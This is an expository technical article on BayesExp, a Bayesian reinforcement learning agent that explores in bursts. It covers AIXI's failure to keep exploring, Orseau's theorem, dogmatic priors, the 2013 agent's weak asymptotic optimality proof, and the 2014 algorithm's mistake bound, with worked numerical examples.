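# BayesExp: a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent with bursts of exploration

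## Why a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

BayesExp is a theoretical agent in reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible in an unknown environment. It normally takes the action with the highest expected reward given its current beliefs, but explores for a fixed period when it could still learn a lot about its environment. Tor Lattimore introduced it in a 2013 doctoral thesis, *Theory of general reinforcement learning*. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) gives the same name to a second algorithm, which uses a different signal to decide when to explore. Both address a defect in the Bayes-optimal agent, which always takes the best action according to its beliefs. In a rich enough class of environments, that agent can stop exploring too early and receive less reward than it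 could have from then on.

### The setting

At each time step t, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on the history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. The agent does not know the true environment, μ.

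Most reinforcement learning theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next observation and reward depend only on the last observation and the latest action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) and nearly all the work on BayesExp drop that assumption. Without it, a lever may behave differently on its thousandth pull, or give a reward only if the agent took a particular action long ago.

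The agent multiplies the reward at step k by a discount weight γ_k. The weights have a finite sum, which keeps the total reward from diverging. Γ_t is the sum of the weights from step t onwards. The value of a policy is the expected weighted sum of the rewards still to come, divided by Γ_t. This division keeps the value between 0 and 1, and a constant reward of 1/2 has value 1/2. V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in environment ν after the current history, and V(best, ν) is the highest value that any policy attains there.

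The discount determines how far ahead the agent looks. The effective horizon H_t(ε) is the smallest number of steps k for which Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t is at most ε, so rewards after that can change the value by at most ε. Under geometric discounting, where γ_k is the k-th power of a constant, the horizon is the same at every t. For a constant of 0.99, H(0.1) is 230 steps, because 230 is the smallest k for which 0.99^k is below 0.1. With weights 1/k², the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, and at step 1,000 H_t(0.1) is already about 9,000 steps. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter argued for allowing such growing horizons, partly on the grounds that people also become less short-sighted with age.

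The agent starts with a countable class of environments that contains μ, and gives each environment ν in it a positive prior weight w(ν). After a history h, Bayes' rule turns this into a current weight w(ν | h). The mixture ξ is the average of all the environments under the current weights, and the value of a policy in the mixture is the same average of its values:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν | h) V(π, ν), summed over all ν in the class.

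The Bayes-optimal policy, B for short, is the one that maximises this quantity. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent over all computable environments, with prior weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Simple environments therefore start with more weight. The question behind it, in the informal wording of *AIXIjs*, a browser demonstration of these agents, is what would count as rational behaviour if one assumed very little about the environment and computation were no obstacle. (It would have to be no obstacle, since no program can compute AIXI.)

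AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments under AIXI's prior, but it does not achieve the highest reward in every individual environment (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026).

### What the agent learns about its own policy

A Bayesian agent that follows a policy π in μ learns to predict how well π will do. The difference between its estimate, V(π, ξ), and the true value, V(π, μ), goes to zero with probability 1. This is called on-policy value convergence. It holds because the mixture ξ gives every event at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. By a theorem on merging that Leike uses, the predictions of ξ and μ about the whole future therefore converge in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Values lie between 0 and 1, so V(π,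 ξ) and V(π, μ) cannot differ by more than this distance.

The guarantee covers only the policy that the agent follows. Suppose an agent only ever pulls the left lever. It learns what reward the left lever gives, but its estimate for the right lever can stay at the prior's value because it gets no data about that lever. An estimate that is too high tends to be corrected, since the agent tries the lever and gets less than it expected, but an estimate that is too low can last forever because the agent has no reason to try the lever. Lattimore and Hutter (2014) add exploration for this reason, arguing that to choose well, an agent must predict the consequences of all its actions, including those it ends up not taking.

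A Bayes-optimal agent still explores when the expected gain is large enough. Suppose one lever always pays 1/2, and another either always pays 1, with probability p, or always pays 0. A single pull of the second lever reveals which. With geometric discounting at 0.99, the normalized expected value of trying it is p + (1 − p) × 0.99/2, which exceeds 1/2 when p is above about 0.0099. The agent will therefore try the second lever even if the chance that it pays 1 is only one in a hundred.

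Now suppose that finding out takes longer. The agent must go n steps without reward, after which it receives 1 per step forever with probability p and otherwise returns to 1/2 per step. The expected value of exploring is 0.99^n × (1 + p)/2, compared with 1/2 for not exploring. At p = 0.1, the agent explores if n is nine but not if it is ten. At n = 69, it declines even if p is 1, which is the right choice given its discounting. The Bayes-optimal agent B explores while it expects exploring to increase its return, but once it declines, it may receive no further evidence that could change its decision.

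### Three standards for learning to act well

We need a standard that does not depend on the prior to describe what goes wrong. Lattimore and Hutter defined two versions of asymptotic optimality in 2011, both based on the gap V(best, μ) − V(π, μ) along the agent's own history. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class if, for every μ in the class, the gap goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, for every μ in the class, the average of the gap over time goes to zero with probability 1.

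Suppose an agent's gap is 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 at every other step. By step 1,024 the gap has been 1 eleven times, for an average of about 0.011, and the average keeps falling towards zero. The agent is therefore weakly optimal, but it is not strongly optimal, because the gap itself keeps returning to 1. A weakly optimal agent can thus make infinitely many bad mistakes, provided that the fraction of time it spends on them tends to zero.

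The third version, asymptotic optimality in mean, requires the expected gap at step t to go to zero. The sequence above does not meet this requirement either, because it is not random and so its expected gap at each step is the gap itself. A gap of 1 that occurs at step t with probability 1/t, independently of the other steps, would meet it, even though such gaps keep occurring forever. Leike notes that neither the weak version nor the in-mean version implies the other. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proved the in-mean version for another agent, which acts on environments drawn at random from its beliefs.

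The weaker standards are useful because the strong one cannot always be met. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments with a computable discount. Such a policy would have to stop exploring at some point, and an environment can change after that point. The result does not carry over to randomised policies. All three standards compare the agent only with the best that is still possible from its current position, so an agent in a trap, a part of the environment where it can never win back lost reward, counts as optimal.

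### Orseau's theorem

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, including stochastic ones. Laurent Orseau refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) and returned to the question in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). In Leike's restatement, if the class includes every computable environment, then no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in it, whatever the prior.

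In an environment μ with two actions, "stay" gives a reward of 1/2, and "leave" sends the agent down a path with no reward before bringing it back. If the agent leaves at step t, the path is H_t(1/t) steps long, so at most a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight is left when it returns, and the value of leaving is at most 1/t. The best policy in μ is to always stay, which has value 1/2.

Suppose B left infinitely often. At the times t when it leaves, its true value is at most 1/t, which goes to zero. By on-policy convergence, its estimate V(B, ξ) also goes to zero along these times, so it eventually falls below w(μ)/2.

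But the estimate can't go that low. The agent could always switch to staying for ever, which is worth 1/2 if μ is the truth and at least 0 otherwise, so its best expected value is at least w(μ | h)/2. Because μ is deterministic and every step so far has agreed with it, the weight w(μ | h) never drops below the prior weight w(μ). The estimate is therefore always at least w(μ)/2, which contradicts the last paragraph. So B leaves only finitely many times, and from some step t0 onwards it always stays.

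For instance, if w(μ) is 0.01, the floor is 0.005, and the true value of leaving is below that after step 200. How soon the agent's estimate gets close to the true value depends on the rest of the prior.

Staying is optimal in μ, but not in a second environment that is identical to μ until t0 and in which "leave" then gives a reward of 1 immediately and at every later step. (If the agent first had to follow a long path without reward, discounting would make the gap smaller.) B receives the same history in both environments, so it stays in the second one too, and gets 1/2 forever when it could have had 1. The gap is 1/2 at every step from t0 on, and so is its long-run average, so B fails all three standards.

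This second environment is computable, since t0 is just a number, so the agent's prior gives it positive weight. Nothing the agent observes ever counts against it. Orseau calls the phenomenon the "good enough effect".

A simpler class shows more easily why the agent does not go back and check. Let the class contain only μ, with weight 1/2, and for each k an environment where "leave" gives reward 1 from step k onward, with weight 2^(−k−1). Suppose the agent leaves at step 10 and gets no reward. That rules out every k up to 10. The remaining environments have a total prior weight of 2^(−11), so the odds that leaving will ever be rewarded are now 1 to 1,024. Another try could gain the agent at most 1/2, and if μ is true the agent would lose nearly 1/2. The odds do not improve while the agent waits, because staying produces no evidence. Since prior weights must add up to 1, the total weight on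 changes after step k must approach zero as k grows, even though the true environment could change arbitrarily late.

Lattimore and Hutter called the result somewhat surprising, since people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploring and exploiting in a principled way. In AIXI's defense, the bad environment depends on t0, which depends on the agent's own prior, and if t0 is a large number with no short description, the environment has little prior weight. No policy does better than AIXI on average under AIXI's own prior. This defense is sound, but it means that AIXI's claim to optimality depends on how good its prior is.

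### The dogmatic prior

Leike shows how bad a prior can be with a construction that starts from any computable deterministic policy π, however poor, and a small number ε. The construction pairs each environment ν with a twin that behaves exactly like ν as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the agent first departs from π. It then moves a share 1 − ε of each environment's prior weight to its twin. Every computable environment still has positive weight, so this is still a legitimate prior for AIXI.

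While the agent follows π, its observations can't distinguish an environment from its twin, so their relative weights stay the same as in the prior. Departing from π is therefore worth at most ε, because it yields at most 1 with weight ε and 0 with weight 1 − ε. The agent follows π as long as it expects π to yield more than ε. With ε = 0.01, it will stick to any policy whose expected value stays above 0.01. When AIXI predicts a binary sequence and receives reward 1 for each correct bit, it can end up getting a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random.

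Orseau's theorem holds for every prior, but the agent may explore for a long time before it stops, and the environment in which it fails is constructed specifically for that agent. With a dogmatic prior, the agent may not explore at all, and it does badly even in quite ordinary environments.

The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the choice of universal machine, the reference computer that runs the programs, and the dogmatic prior amounts to an odd choice of machine. For pure prediction the choice hardly matters, since changing the machine changes the number of errors on a deterministic computable sequence by at most a constant, but AIXI has no such guarantee. By Leike's bounds, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run ordinary programs when ε is 0.01, so it is not very different from an ordinary one. Leike proposes to count these machines as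 unnatural, but nobody has a general criterion that does so. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, also accepts that AIXI with a bad prior does not converge to acting optimally.

### Where the Bayes-optimal agent succeeds

Hutter also proved a positive result, the self-optimizing theorem. Suppose there is a sequence of policies π_1, π_2, … such that, for every ν in the class, the gap V(best, ν) − V(π_t, ν) goes to zero along the history that B produces in μ. Then B's own gap in μ goes to zero as well. The proof is one line:

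w(μ | h) (V(best, μ) − V(B, μ)) ≤ Σ w(ν | h) (V(best, ν) − V(B, ν)) ≤ Σ w(ν | h) (V(best, ν) − V(π_t, ν)).

The first step adds only nonnegative terms. The second step holds because B has the highest average value of all policies. The right-hand side goes to zero by assumption, and the weight of the true environment does not, so B's gap must go to zero.

The standard application is to finite-state Markov decision processes that are ergodic, meaning that every policy gets from any state to any other in finite expected time. We can choose a π_t that ignores everything before step t, explores from scratch, and then exploits what it finds. Learning such an environment to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps, say 1,000. If the effective horizon grows without limit, those steps become a negligible part of it. With the 1/k² weights above, they are about 0.01% of H_t(0.1) by step 1,000,000.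 The condition then holds on any history, so B is strongly asymptotically optimal.

The theorem depends on both a growing horizon and a prior that covers only ergodic processes. Under geometric discounting at 0.99, the horizon stays at 230 steps, so 1,000 steps of exploration always exceed it, and a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on a poor policy even in an ergodic environment. AIXI's prior covers everything computable, so the theorem does not apply to AIXI even when its true environment is ergodic.

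Leike remarks that the theorem has caused much confusion because Hutter's statement of it leaves unclear which policy generates the history. Making that policy explicit allows a more general version, in which another policy generates the history and B is evaluated on it. If that policy explores enough, B's value on its history approaches the best possible. The Bayes-optimal policy can therefore make good use of another policy's exploration, which suggests exploring for a while and then switching to B. It is difficult to know when to switch because the remaining gap in value depends on μ, which the agent does not know. The agent needs a signal it can compute from its own beliefs, and the 2013 agent uses how much it still expects to learn.

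## The 2013 agent: exploring when much can be learned

### Information gain

The entropy of an agent's current weights, −Σ w(ν | h) log w(ν | h), measures its uncertainty about its environment. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is in bits. It is zero when one environment has all the weight, and one bit when two environments have weight 1/2 each. The information gain from a stretch of experience is the fall in entropy over that stretch. The agent cannot know the gain in advance, but for any policy it can compute the gain it expects under the mixture ξ.

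Suppose two environments are equally likely, and the agent can toss a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 in one and 0.4 in the other. One toss changes the weights from one half each to 0.6 and 0.4, which lowers the entropy from one bit to 0.971 bits, a gain of 0.029 bits. Two tosses agree with probability 0.52, and the weights are then 9/13 and 4/13, with an entropy of 0.891 bits. If the tosses differ, they cancel out and the entropy is still one bit. The expected gain from two tosses is therefore 0.057 bits. If the agent explores only for an expected gain above 0.05 bits, it will toss the coin if it looks two steps ahead, but not if it looks only one.

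A particular observation can also increase the entropy. If the first environment already has weight 0.9, tails lowers that to 0.86, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.59 bits. The expected gain, however, is never negative. By Bayes' rule, an observation e multiplies the weight of ν by ν(e)/ξ(e), and from this *AIXIjs* derives

expected gain of π = Σ w(ν | h) KL(ν, ξ), summed over all ν in the class.

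Here KL(ν, ξ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(ν(e)/ξ(e)) when the agent follows π and the observations come from ν. It is zero if ν and ξ make the same predictions and positive otherwise. The agent thus expects to learn most from a policy under which the environments it considers plausible predict different observations.

*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent that ignores reward and follows the information-seeking policy, which maximises this quantity. An earlier agent of Orseau's looked for observations that it could not predict. This works in deterministic environments, where all unpredictability comes from not knowing which environment is the true one, but it fails in random environments. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Laurent Orseau on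 Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that the earlier agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

Adding a second coin, which is fair in both environments, shows the problem. A toss of it has an entropy of one bit but yields no information. The first toss of the biased coin also has an entropy of one bit, because heads and tails are equally likely under the mixture. After that toss, the agent can predict the biased coin slightly better, so the entropy of the next toss is 0.999 bits. The fair coin's entropy stays at one bit because there is nothing to learn from it. An agent that seeks entropy over two tosses will therefore choose the fair coin, while the information-seeking agent will choose the biased one.

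Orseau and colleagues showed that their 2013 agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which the Bayes-optimal policy B cannot do. The agent learns this by following the information-seeking policy for limited periods.

### The algorithm

Lattimore's agent needs a sequence of positive thresholds ε_1, ε_2, …, fixed in advance, that never rise and tend to zero. At step t it does the following:

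1. Compute the effective horizon H_t(ε_t), and the largest expected information gain that any policy can achieve over that many steps.
2. If this gain is greater than ε_t, follow the information-seeking policy for H_t(ε_t) steps, then return to line 1.
3. Otherwise, take one action of the Bayes-optimal policy B, then return to line 1.

The threshold ε_t sets both how much the agent must expect to learn before it explores and how long the exploration burst lasts, since a smaller ε_t means a longer horizon. The agent does not reconsider during a burst, but between bursts it checks the gain at every step.

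With geometric discounting at 0.99 and ε_t = 0.05, the horizon is 299 steps. The agent would therefore toss the biased coin from the example, even though a single toss yields less information than the threshold. It would never start a burst for the fair coin.

### Why bursts recur and last a whole horizon

The thresholds tend to zero so that the agent always returns to exploring. Leike shows why this is necessary with a class of environments that have two actions, "stay" and "advance". Staying gives a reward of ε/2. Advancing gives no reward at first, but in environment ν_k, an agent that advances for H_t(ε) steps in a row, starting at step k or later, receives a reward of 1 at every later step. The class also includes an environment ν_∞, in which advancing never leads to a reward.

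For ε = 0.1 and a discount of 0.99, the path is 230 steps long. Staying is worth 0.05, and a successful trip is worth about 0.1. Before step k, an agent in ν_k sees the same things it would see in ν_∞. The path may still open after any number of failed trips, so an agent that stops making trips will lose half of the achievable value in some ν_k. The agent also has to walk the whole path on each trip to find out whether it is open, because the first 229 steps look the same either way.

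Many practical algorithms explore by occasionally taking a random action. Suppose an agent does this with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise stays, and that staying anywhere on the path sends it back to the start. It advances with probability 0.05 at each step, so its chance of completing the path on a given attempt is 0.05^230, or about 10^(−299). Even an agent that acts entirely at random has a chance of only about 6 × 10^(−70). This is why BayesExp commits to a policy for an entire horizon instead of adding random actions to B.

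How often the bursts recur depends on the prior. In the simple class above, B never tries "leave" again after a failed try at step 10, although another try would still yield about 0.011 bits of information. With ε_t = 1/√t, the threshold falls below that at about step 8,000, and BayesExp then tries "leave" again. If this try fails too, the remaining probability is so small that the next burst comes only after more than 10^4,800 steps.

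That extreme result comes from a prior whose weights halve with every step. If the prior weight of a change at step k is instead 1/(2k(k + 1)), the agent follows a failed try at step 1,000 with another before step 10,000. BayesExp fixes the Bayes-optimal agent's permanent failure to explore, but the prior still determines how long it waits.

### The theorem

Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, so its average gap goes to zero. Leike states the result for any countable class of environments, including stochastic ones, that contains the true environment μ. The result requires that the effective horizon not shrink as the agent ages and that H_t(ε_t)/ε_t grow more slowly than t. The second condition limits the time the agent spends on bursts.

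The proof has to show that the agent does well when it is not exploring and that it does not explore too much.

Suppose the best achievable gain at step t is at most ε_t, so that the agent follows B. Write w for the current weight of μ. Every term in the sum for the expected gain is nonnegative, so the term for μ, which is w × KL(μ, ξ), is at most ε_t for every policy. Hence KL(μ, ξ) is at most ε_t/w. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance between two distributions by the square root of half their divergence, here √(ε_t/(2w)). (The inequality is for natural logarithms, but it also holds in bits, with some room to spare.) The predictions of ξ and μ over the next H_t(ε_t) steps are therefore close, and rewards after that can change the value by at most ε_t. So for every policy π,

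|V(π, ξ) − V(π, μ)| ≤ √(ε_t/(2w)) + ε_t.

This guarantee covers all policies at once, including the best one for μ, whereas on-policy convergence covered only the policy that the agent follows. If every estimate is off by at most e, then B, which has the highest estimate, is at most 2e worse than the best policy. Because ε_t tends to zero and, with probability 1, w does not, the gap between B and the best policy at these steps tends to zero.

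To bound the time spent exploring, let E be the entropy of the prior. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the total gain that the agent can expect over its whole life is at most E. Every burst that starts by step n has an expected gain above ε_n, because the thresholds never rise. The expected number of such bursts is therefore less than E/ε_n. Each lasts at most H_n(ε_n) steps, so the expected fraction of the first n steps that the agent spends on bursts is less than

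E × H_n(ε_n)/(ε_n n),

and the theorem's condition makes this go to zero.

This result is about an average over histories, but weak optimality requires one that holds with probability 1. Let S be the sum, over all bursts, of the gain that the agent expects when each burst starts. The average of S is at most E, so S is finite with probability 1. At most S/ε_n bursts can start by step n, and the fraction of time spent on them also goes to zero on every history where S is finite. This holds with probability 1 under ξ, and therefore also under μ, which is part of the mixture.

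A complete proof must also cover the steps just before a burst. B may be nearly optimal then, but BayesExp is about to stop following it, which lowers the agent's value. Each burst can affect about one horizon of steps before it, so on average this loss is of the same order as the loss during bursts. Extending this average-case bound to a result that holds with probability 1 requires a further argument, because the agent's value depends on the chance of a burst soon, even when none comes.

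### The prior and the thresholds

The bound on the number of bursts is useless if E is infinite. Leike states the theorem without any condition on the prior, but *AIXIjs* requires a "finite prior", and Leike mentions elsewhere that the total information gain converges if the prior has finite entropy.

AIXI's weights, 2^(−K(ν)), do not have finite entropy. An environment that changes at step n has a program of about log n + 2 log log n bits plus a constant, enough to write down n and mark where it ends. Its weight is therefore at least a constant times 1/(n log² n), and it adds at least about a constant times 1/(n log n) to the entropy. The sum of these terms over all n is infinite. The argument above therefore does not cover AIXI's prior, though BayesExp may still work with it.

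An easy remedy is to use weights proportional to 2^(−1.1 K(ν)). Every computable environment still has positive weight, and simpler ones still have more. The entropy is now finite because K × 2^(−0.1 K) is bounded and the weights 2^(−K) have a finite sum.

If the thresholds fall quickly, B acts on more accurate estimates, but the agent explores more. The table gives the figures for ε_t = 1/√t and a discount of 0.99. The last column is the bound on B's gap, assuming μ has a current weight of 0.1.

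| Step t | ε_t | Burst length H_t(ε_t) | H_t(ε_t)/(ε_t t) | Bound on B's gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^6 | 0.001 | 688 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 10^8 | 0.0001 | 917 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 10^10 | 0.00001 | 1,146 | 0.011 | 0.014 |

Multiplying the fourth column by E gives a bound on the expected fraction of time spent exploring. For the two equally likely environments with the coin, E is one bit, so the bound after a million steps is 69%. The actual fraction is far lower, since a few hundred tosses are almost enough to identify the true environment. For a prior with an entropy of 100 bits, the bound is too high to be informative even after ten billion steps. The theorem therefore guarantees success in the limit but gives little indication of how long it will take.

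Thresholds of 1/t would fall too fast, because H_t(ε_t)/(ε_t t) would equal the horizon, which does not go to zero. If the horizon grows, the thresholds must fall more slowly. For example, with discount weights e^(−√k)/√k, the horizon grows roughly like √t. Thresholds of 1/√t then violate the condition, but thresholds of t^(−1/4) satisfy it. Leike notes that suitable thresholds always exist if H_t(ε)/t goes to zero for every fixed ε.

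### What no deterministic agent can do

BayesExp is deterministic once it has a rule for breaking ties, and it has to keep exploring forever. Its value is low at the start of any burst of exploration that gives up a lot of reward, no matter how long the agent has been running. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, so a cleverer deterministic design would not avoid this problem.

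Let μ be an environment in which "up" gives 1/2 and "down" gives 0, and suppose a deterministic policy π is strongly optimal. A block is a run of steps that carries a quarter of the remaining discount weight, which is 29 steps at a discount of 0.99. At the start of a block spent entirely on "down", π has a value of at most 3/8, compared with 1/2 for the best policy. Strong optimality allows only finitely many such blocks, so after some step T there are none. Suppose a second environment is the same as μ, except that after T a full block of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy π behaves as before and never unlocks this reward. Its value after T is at most 1/2, whereas always playing "down" would be worth about 3/4.

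Weak optimality permits infinitely many such blocks if they are rare enough, but Lattimore and Hutter showed that even weak optimality is impossible for the discount weights 1/(k(k + 1)). Half of the weight remaining at step t lies beyond step 2t, so a block that matters can last as many steps as the agent has already taken.

In the proof, "up" gives 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4. If a policy plays "down" from some step t to step 2t, its average gap over the first 2t steps is at least 1/64. A weakly optimal policy can therefore do this only finitely often. As before, there is another environment in which such a block, started late enough, unlocks a reward of 1. Exploring there is worth at least 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8, since half of the weight earns 1/4 and the other half earns 1. The policy never plays a block that late, so it earns at most 1/2 and its gap is at least 1/8 from then on.

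Lattimore's 2013 thesis extended this to every discount with some ε for which H_t(ε)/t does not go to zero, including the 1/k² weights from the discussion of effective horizons. A growing horizon helped the Bayes-optimal agent in ergodic Markov decision processes, where exploring takes a fixed number of steps. Over all computable environments, the amount the agent has to explore can grow with its horizon, so a growing horizon no longer gives it that advantage.

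Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal in this class, whatever the discount, because an environment can compute the agent's next action and reward only the other one. This result does not apply to BayesExp because, like AIXI, it is not computable when its class contains all computable environments. Leike later showed that a weakly optimal agent can be limit computable, meaning that for each action, a program can produce a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right one.

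Lattimore's two theorems cover every horizon that never shrinks. If H_t(ε)/t goes to zero for every ε, BayesExp is weakly optimal with suitable thresholds and a prior with finite entropy. Otherwise, no deterministic agent is weakly optimal over all computable environments.

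## The 2014 algorithm: a bound on mistakes for finitely many environments

The 2014 algorithm solves a narrower problem than the 2013 agent, but it has a limit on the number of mistakes, which the theorem about the 2013 agent does not give. The agent knows that the true environment μ is on a list of K environments, and it only has to come within a fixed accuracy ε of the best possible value. A mistake is a step at which the agent's value is more than ε below the best value. A sample-complexity bound is a number of mistakes that the agent exceeds with probability at most δ, whichever environment on the list is the true one.

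Lattimore and Hutter prove a bound of this kind for the 2014 algorithm, but they do not prove weak asymptotic optimality. Because ε stays fixed, the agent may remain slightly worse than optimal forever, so its average gap need not go to zero. They leave countable classes, such as the class of all computable environments, to future work.

The 2014 algorithm explores when an environment on its list and the mixture ξ make sufficiently different predictions, as measured by total variation distance. This criterion replaces expected information gain.

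This section uses geometric discounting with a constant γ, and values run from 0 to 1/(1−γ). The running example uses K = 10, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. Values then lie between 0 and 10, so ε is one percent of the range.

### The algorithm

Every environment starts with weight 1/K and a counter at zero. The horizon d is the number of steps after which the remaining rewards can add at most ε/12 to the value, which is 68 steps in the example. The agent then repeats the following:

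1. Collect the candidate policies, which are the optimal policy of each environment still on the list and the Bayes-optimal policy B.
2. For each candidate policy and each remaining environment, compute the total variation distance between the environment's predictions for the next d steps and those of the mixture.
3. If the largest distance exceeds ε(1−γ)/4, follow the policy that produced it for d steps. Add to each environment's counter the square of its distance from the mixture under that policy. After the burst, eliminate every environment whose counter exceeds log(4K/δ²).
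4. Otherwise, take one step of B, and add to each counter the square of the environment's distance from the mixture for that single step.

In the example, a burst starts when the largest distance exceeds 0.0025, and an environment leaves the list when its counter passes 9.68.

The agent has to eliminate environments because the trigger ignores their weights. Information gain weights each environment by the agent's current belief in it, so an environment that the evidence has nearly ruled out hardly affects the 2013 agent. In the 2014 algorithm, an environment with a weight of one in a billion can start a burst as easily as a likely one. If it stayed on the list, it would keep starting bursts forever, because its predictions would keep being wrong.

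Restricting the 2014 algorithm to K + 1 candidate policies also prevents one kind of pointless exploration. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) object to agents that explore whatever is most uncertain. If one option returns between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, the first is more uncertain, but there is no point in trying it. They call BayesExp irrational for this reason, referring to the version for countable classes. The 2014 algorithm avoids this error because the optimal policies for the remaining environments never choose an option that is best in none of them. It still chooses the candidate with the most disagreement, which may not be the most promising one.

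The restriction has a drawback. Suppose the agent could give up a little reward to read a map that shows which environment it is in. An agent that already knew its environment would not read the map, so none of the K optimal policies reads it. The 2014 algorithm therefore reads it only if B does.

### Why the number of mistakes is finite

Lattimore and Hutter prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent makes at most

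416 K d / (ε²(1−γ)²) × log(4K/δ²)

mistakes. The proof first shows that the agent is unlikely to eliminate the true environment. Let r be the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far, divided by the probability that μ gave to it. Because the mixture, taken over all K original environments, includes μ with weight 1/K, r never falls below 1/K. If the two differ by a distance D in their predictions for the next stretch of experience, then √r falls over that stretch, in expectation, by at least a factor of e^(−D²/2).

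Let S be the sum of the squared distances on μ's counter. Then e^(S/2) × √r has an expected value of at most 1. Since √r is at least 1/√K, the expected value of e^(S/2) is at most √K. By Markov's inequality, e^(S/2) reaches 2√K/δ with probability at most δ/2. This happens exactly when S reaches log(4K/δ²), which is why the algorithm uses that limit.

The counters also limit the number of bursts. Each burst adds more than the square of ε(1−γ)/4 to the counter of at least one remaining environment. In the example, that square is 0.00000625, so a single environment can account for about 1.55 million bursts before it leaves the list, and all ten for about 15.5 million. The limit holds on every history, so the 2014 algorithm eventually stops exploring for good, whereas the 2013 agent may have to explore forever.

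Between bursts, B is close to optimal. If no distance exceeds ε(1−γ)/4, the mixture's estimate of what a candidate policy will earn over d steps is off by at most ε/4. As long as μ is on the list, its optimal policy is a candidate, and so is B. The agent needs accurate estimates only for these two policies, and by the same reasoning as for the 2013 agent, B is at most ε/2 worse than the best policy over d steps. Later rewards add at most ε/12 to this gap, so B is within 7ε/12 of the best value.

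As with the 2013 agent, however, an approaching burst lowers the agent's value before it starts. Suppose a burst is certain to come and will lower the agent's value by 1 when it starts. With a discount factor of 0.9, it lowers the value by 0.11 when it is still 21 steps away. The agent's value is then more than ε = 0.1 below that of B, even if it takes the best action at every step before the burst, so those steps can count as mistakes too.

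Lattimore and Hutter use failure phases only in the proof, to count mistakes. A failure phase is a run of d steps that begins at a mistake made outside any burst or earlier failure phase, while μ is still on the list. The agent cannot tell when it is in one, since that depends on μ.

A burst that starts at distance D lowers the value by at most about 4D/(1−γ), which equals ε at the threshold. Since B is within 7ε/12 of the best value and rewards beyond the horizon account for at most ε/6, a failure phase can begin only if the expected loss from bursts in the next d steps is at least ε/4. Each failure phase therefore begins with a real chance of a burst soon, and if enough of them begin, bursts will occur and use up the counters.

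In the example, the sum of 4D over all bursts is at most about 155,000, and each failure phase adds at least 0.0025 to it in expectation. So the expected number of failure phases is at most about 62 million. To get a bound that holds with high probability, Lattimore and Hutter allow for 387 million failure phases.

### The size of the bound

At 68 steps each, the bursts in the example take up to 1.05 × 10^9 steps and the failure phases up to 2.63 × 10^10, for a total of about 2.7 × 10^10 mistakes. That many steps would take almost 870 years at one step per second. The agent looks only 68 steps ahead, so the theorem does not rule out mistakes for 400 million horizons in a row.

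This figure is a worst-case limit on the total number of mistakes over an infinite lifetime, whenever they occur. It does not estimate how long learning takes. The theorem would also hold for an agent that made a hundred mistakes. Lattimore and Hutter remark that a better choice of constants in the proof would roughly halve the figure.

Most of the total comes from counting steps at which the agent acts well but is about to explore. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, point out for an earlier algorithm that the proof becomes much easier if one counts only bad actions, those that would leave the agent more than ε short of the optimal value even if it acted optimally afterwards. The same argument works here, so the failure phases no longer add to the total and the limit falls to about a billion.

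The discount has the largest effect on the bound. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by nearly 1,400, to 3.8 × 10^13. Reducing δ to a tenth of its value, which makes a violation much less likely, increases the bound by only about half. For an actual agent, these comparisons are more useful than the number itself.

### How much better an algorithm could do

Lattimore and Hutter also show that for some lists of K environments, no algorithm can do much better. Their example has two levers, and time is divided into long phases. The first lever always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 or 0, and the chance of a 1 is slightly below 1/2 until a certain phase and slightly above it from then on. The environments differ only in which phase that is.

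The first lever gives the agent no information, so at the start of each phase it has to test the second. A reliable test takes on the order of (1/ε²) log(K/δ) pulls, or about 530 in the running example if we ignore constants. If the lever has not yet improved, all those pulls are mistakes. In the environment where it improves last, the agent has to pay for a test in every earlier phase, which comes to about 4,800 pulls over nine phases. (The formula in the paper has the second lever start out better and then get worse. An agent could then simply keep pulling it until it got worse, and would pay for only one test. The paper's explanation fits the order given here.)

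The logarithm contains K because the agent must pass every test. To keep the total chance of error below δ, it can allow each test an error probability of only about δ/K. In an ordinary bandit problem, where each lever's odds stay fixed, an algorithm called median elimination avoids the extra factor of log K.
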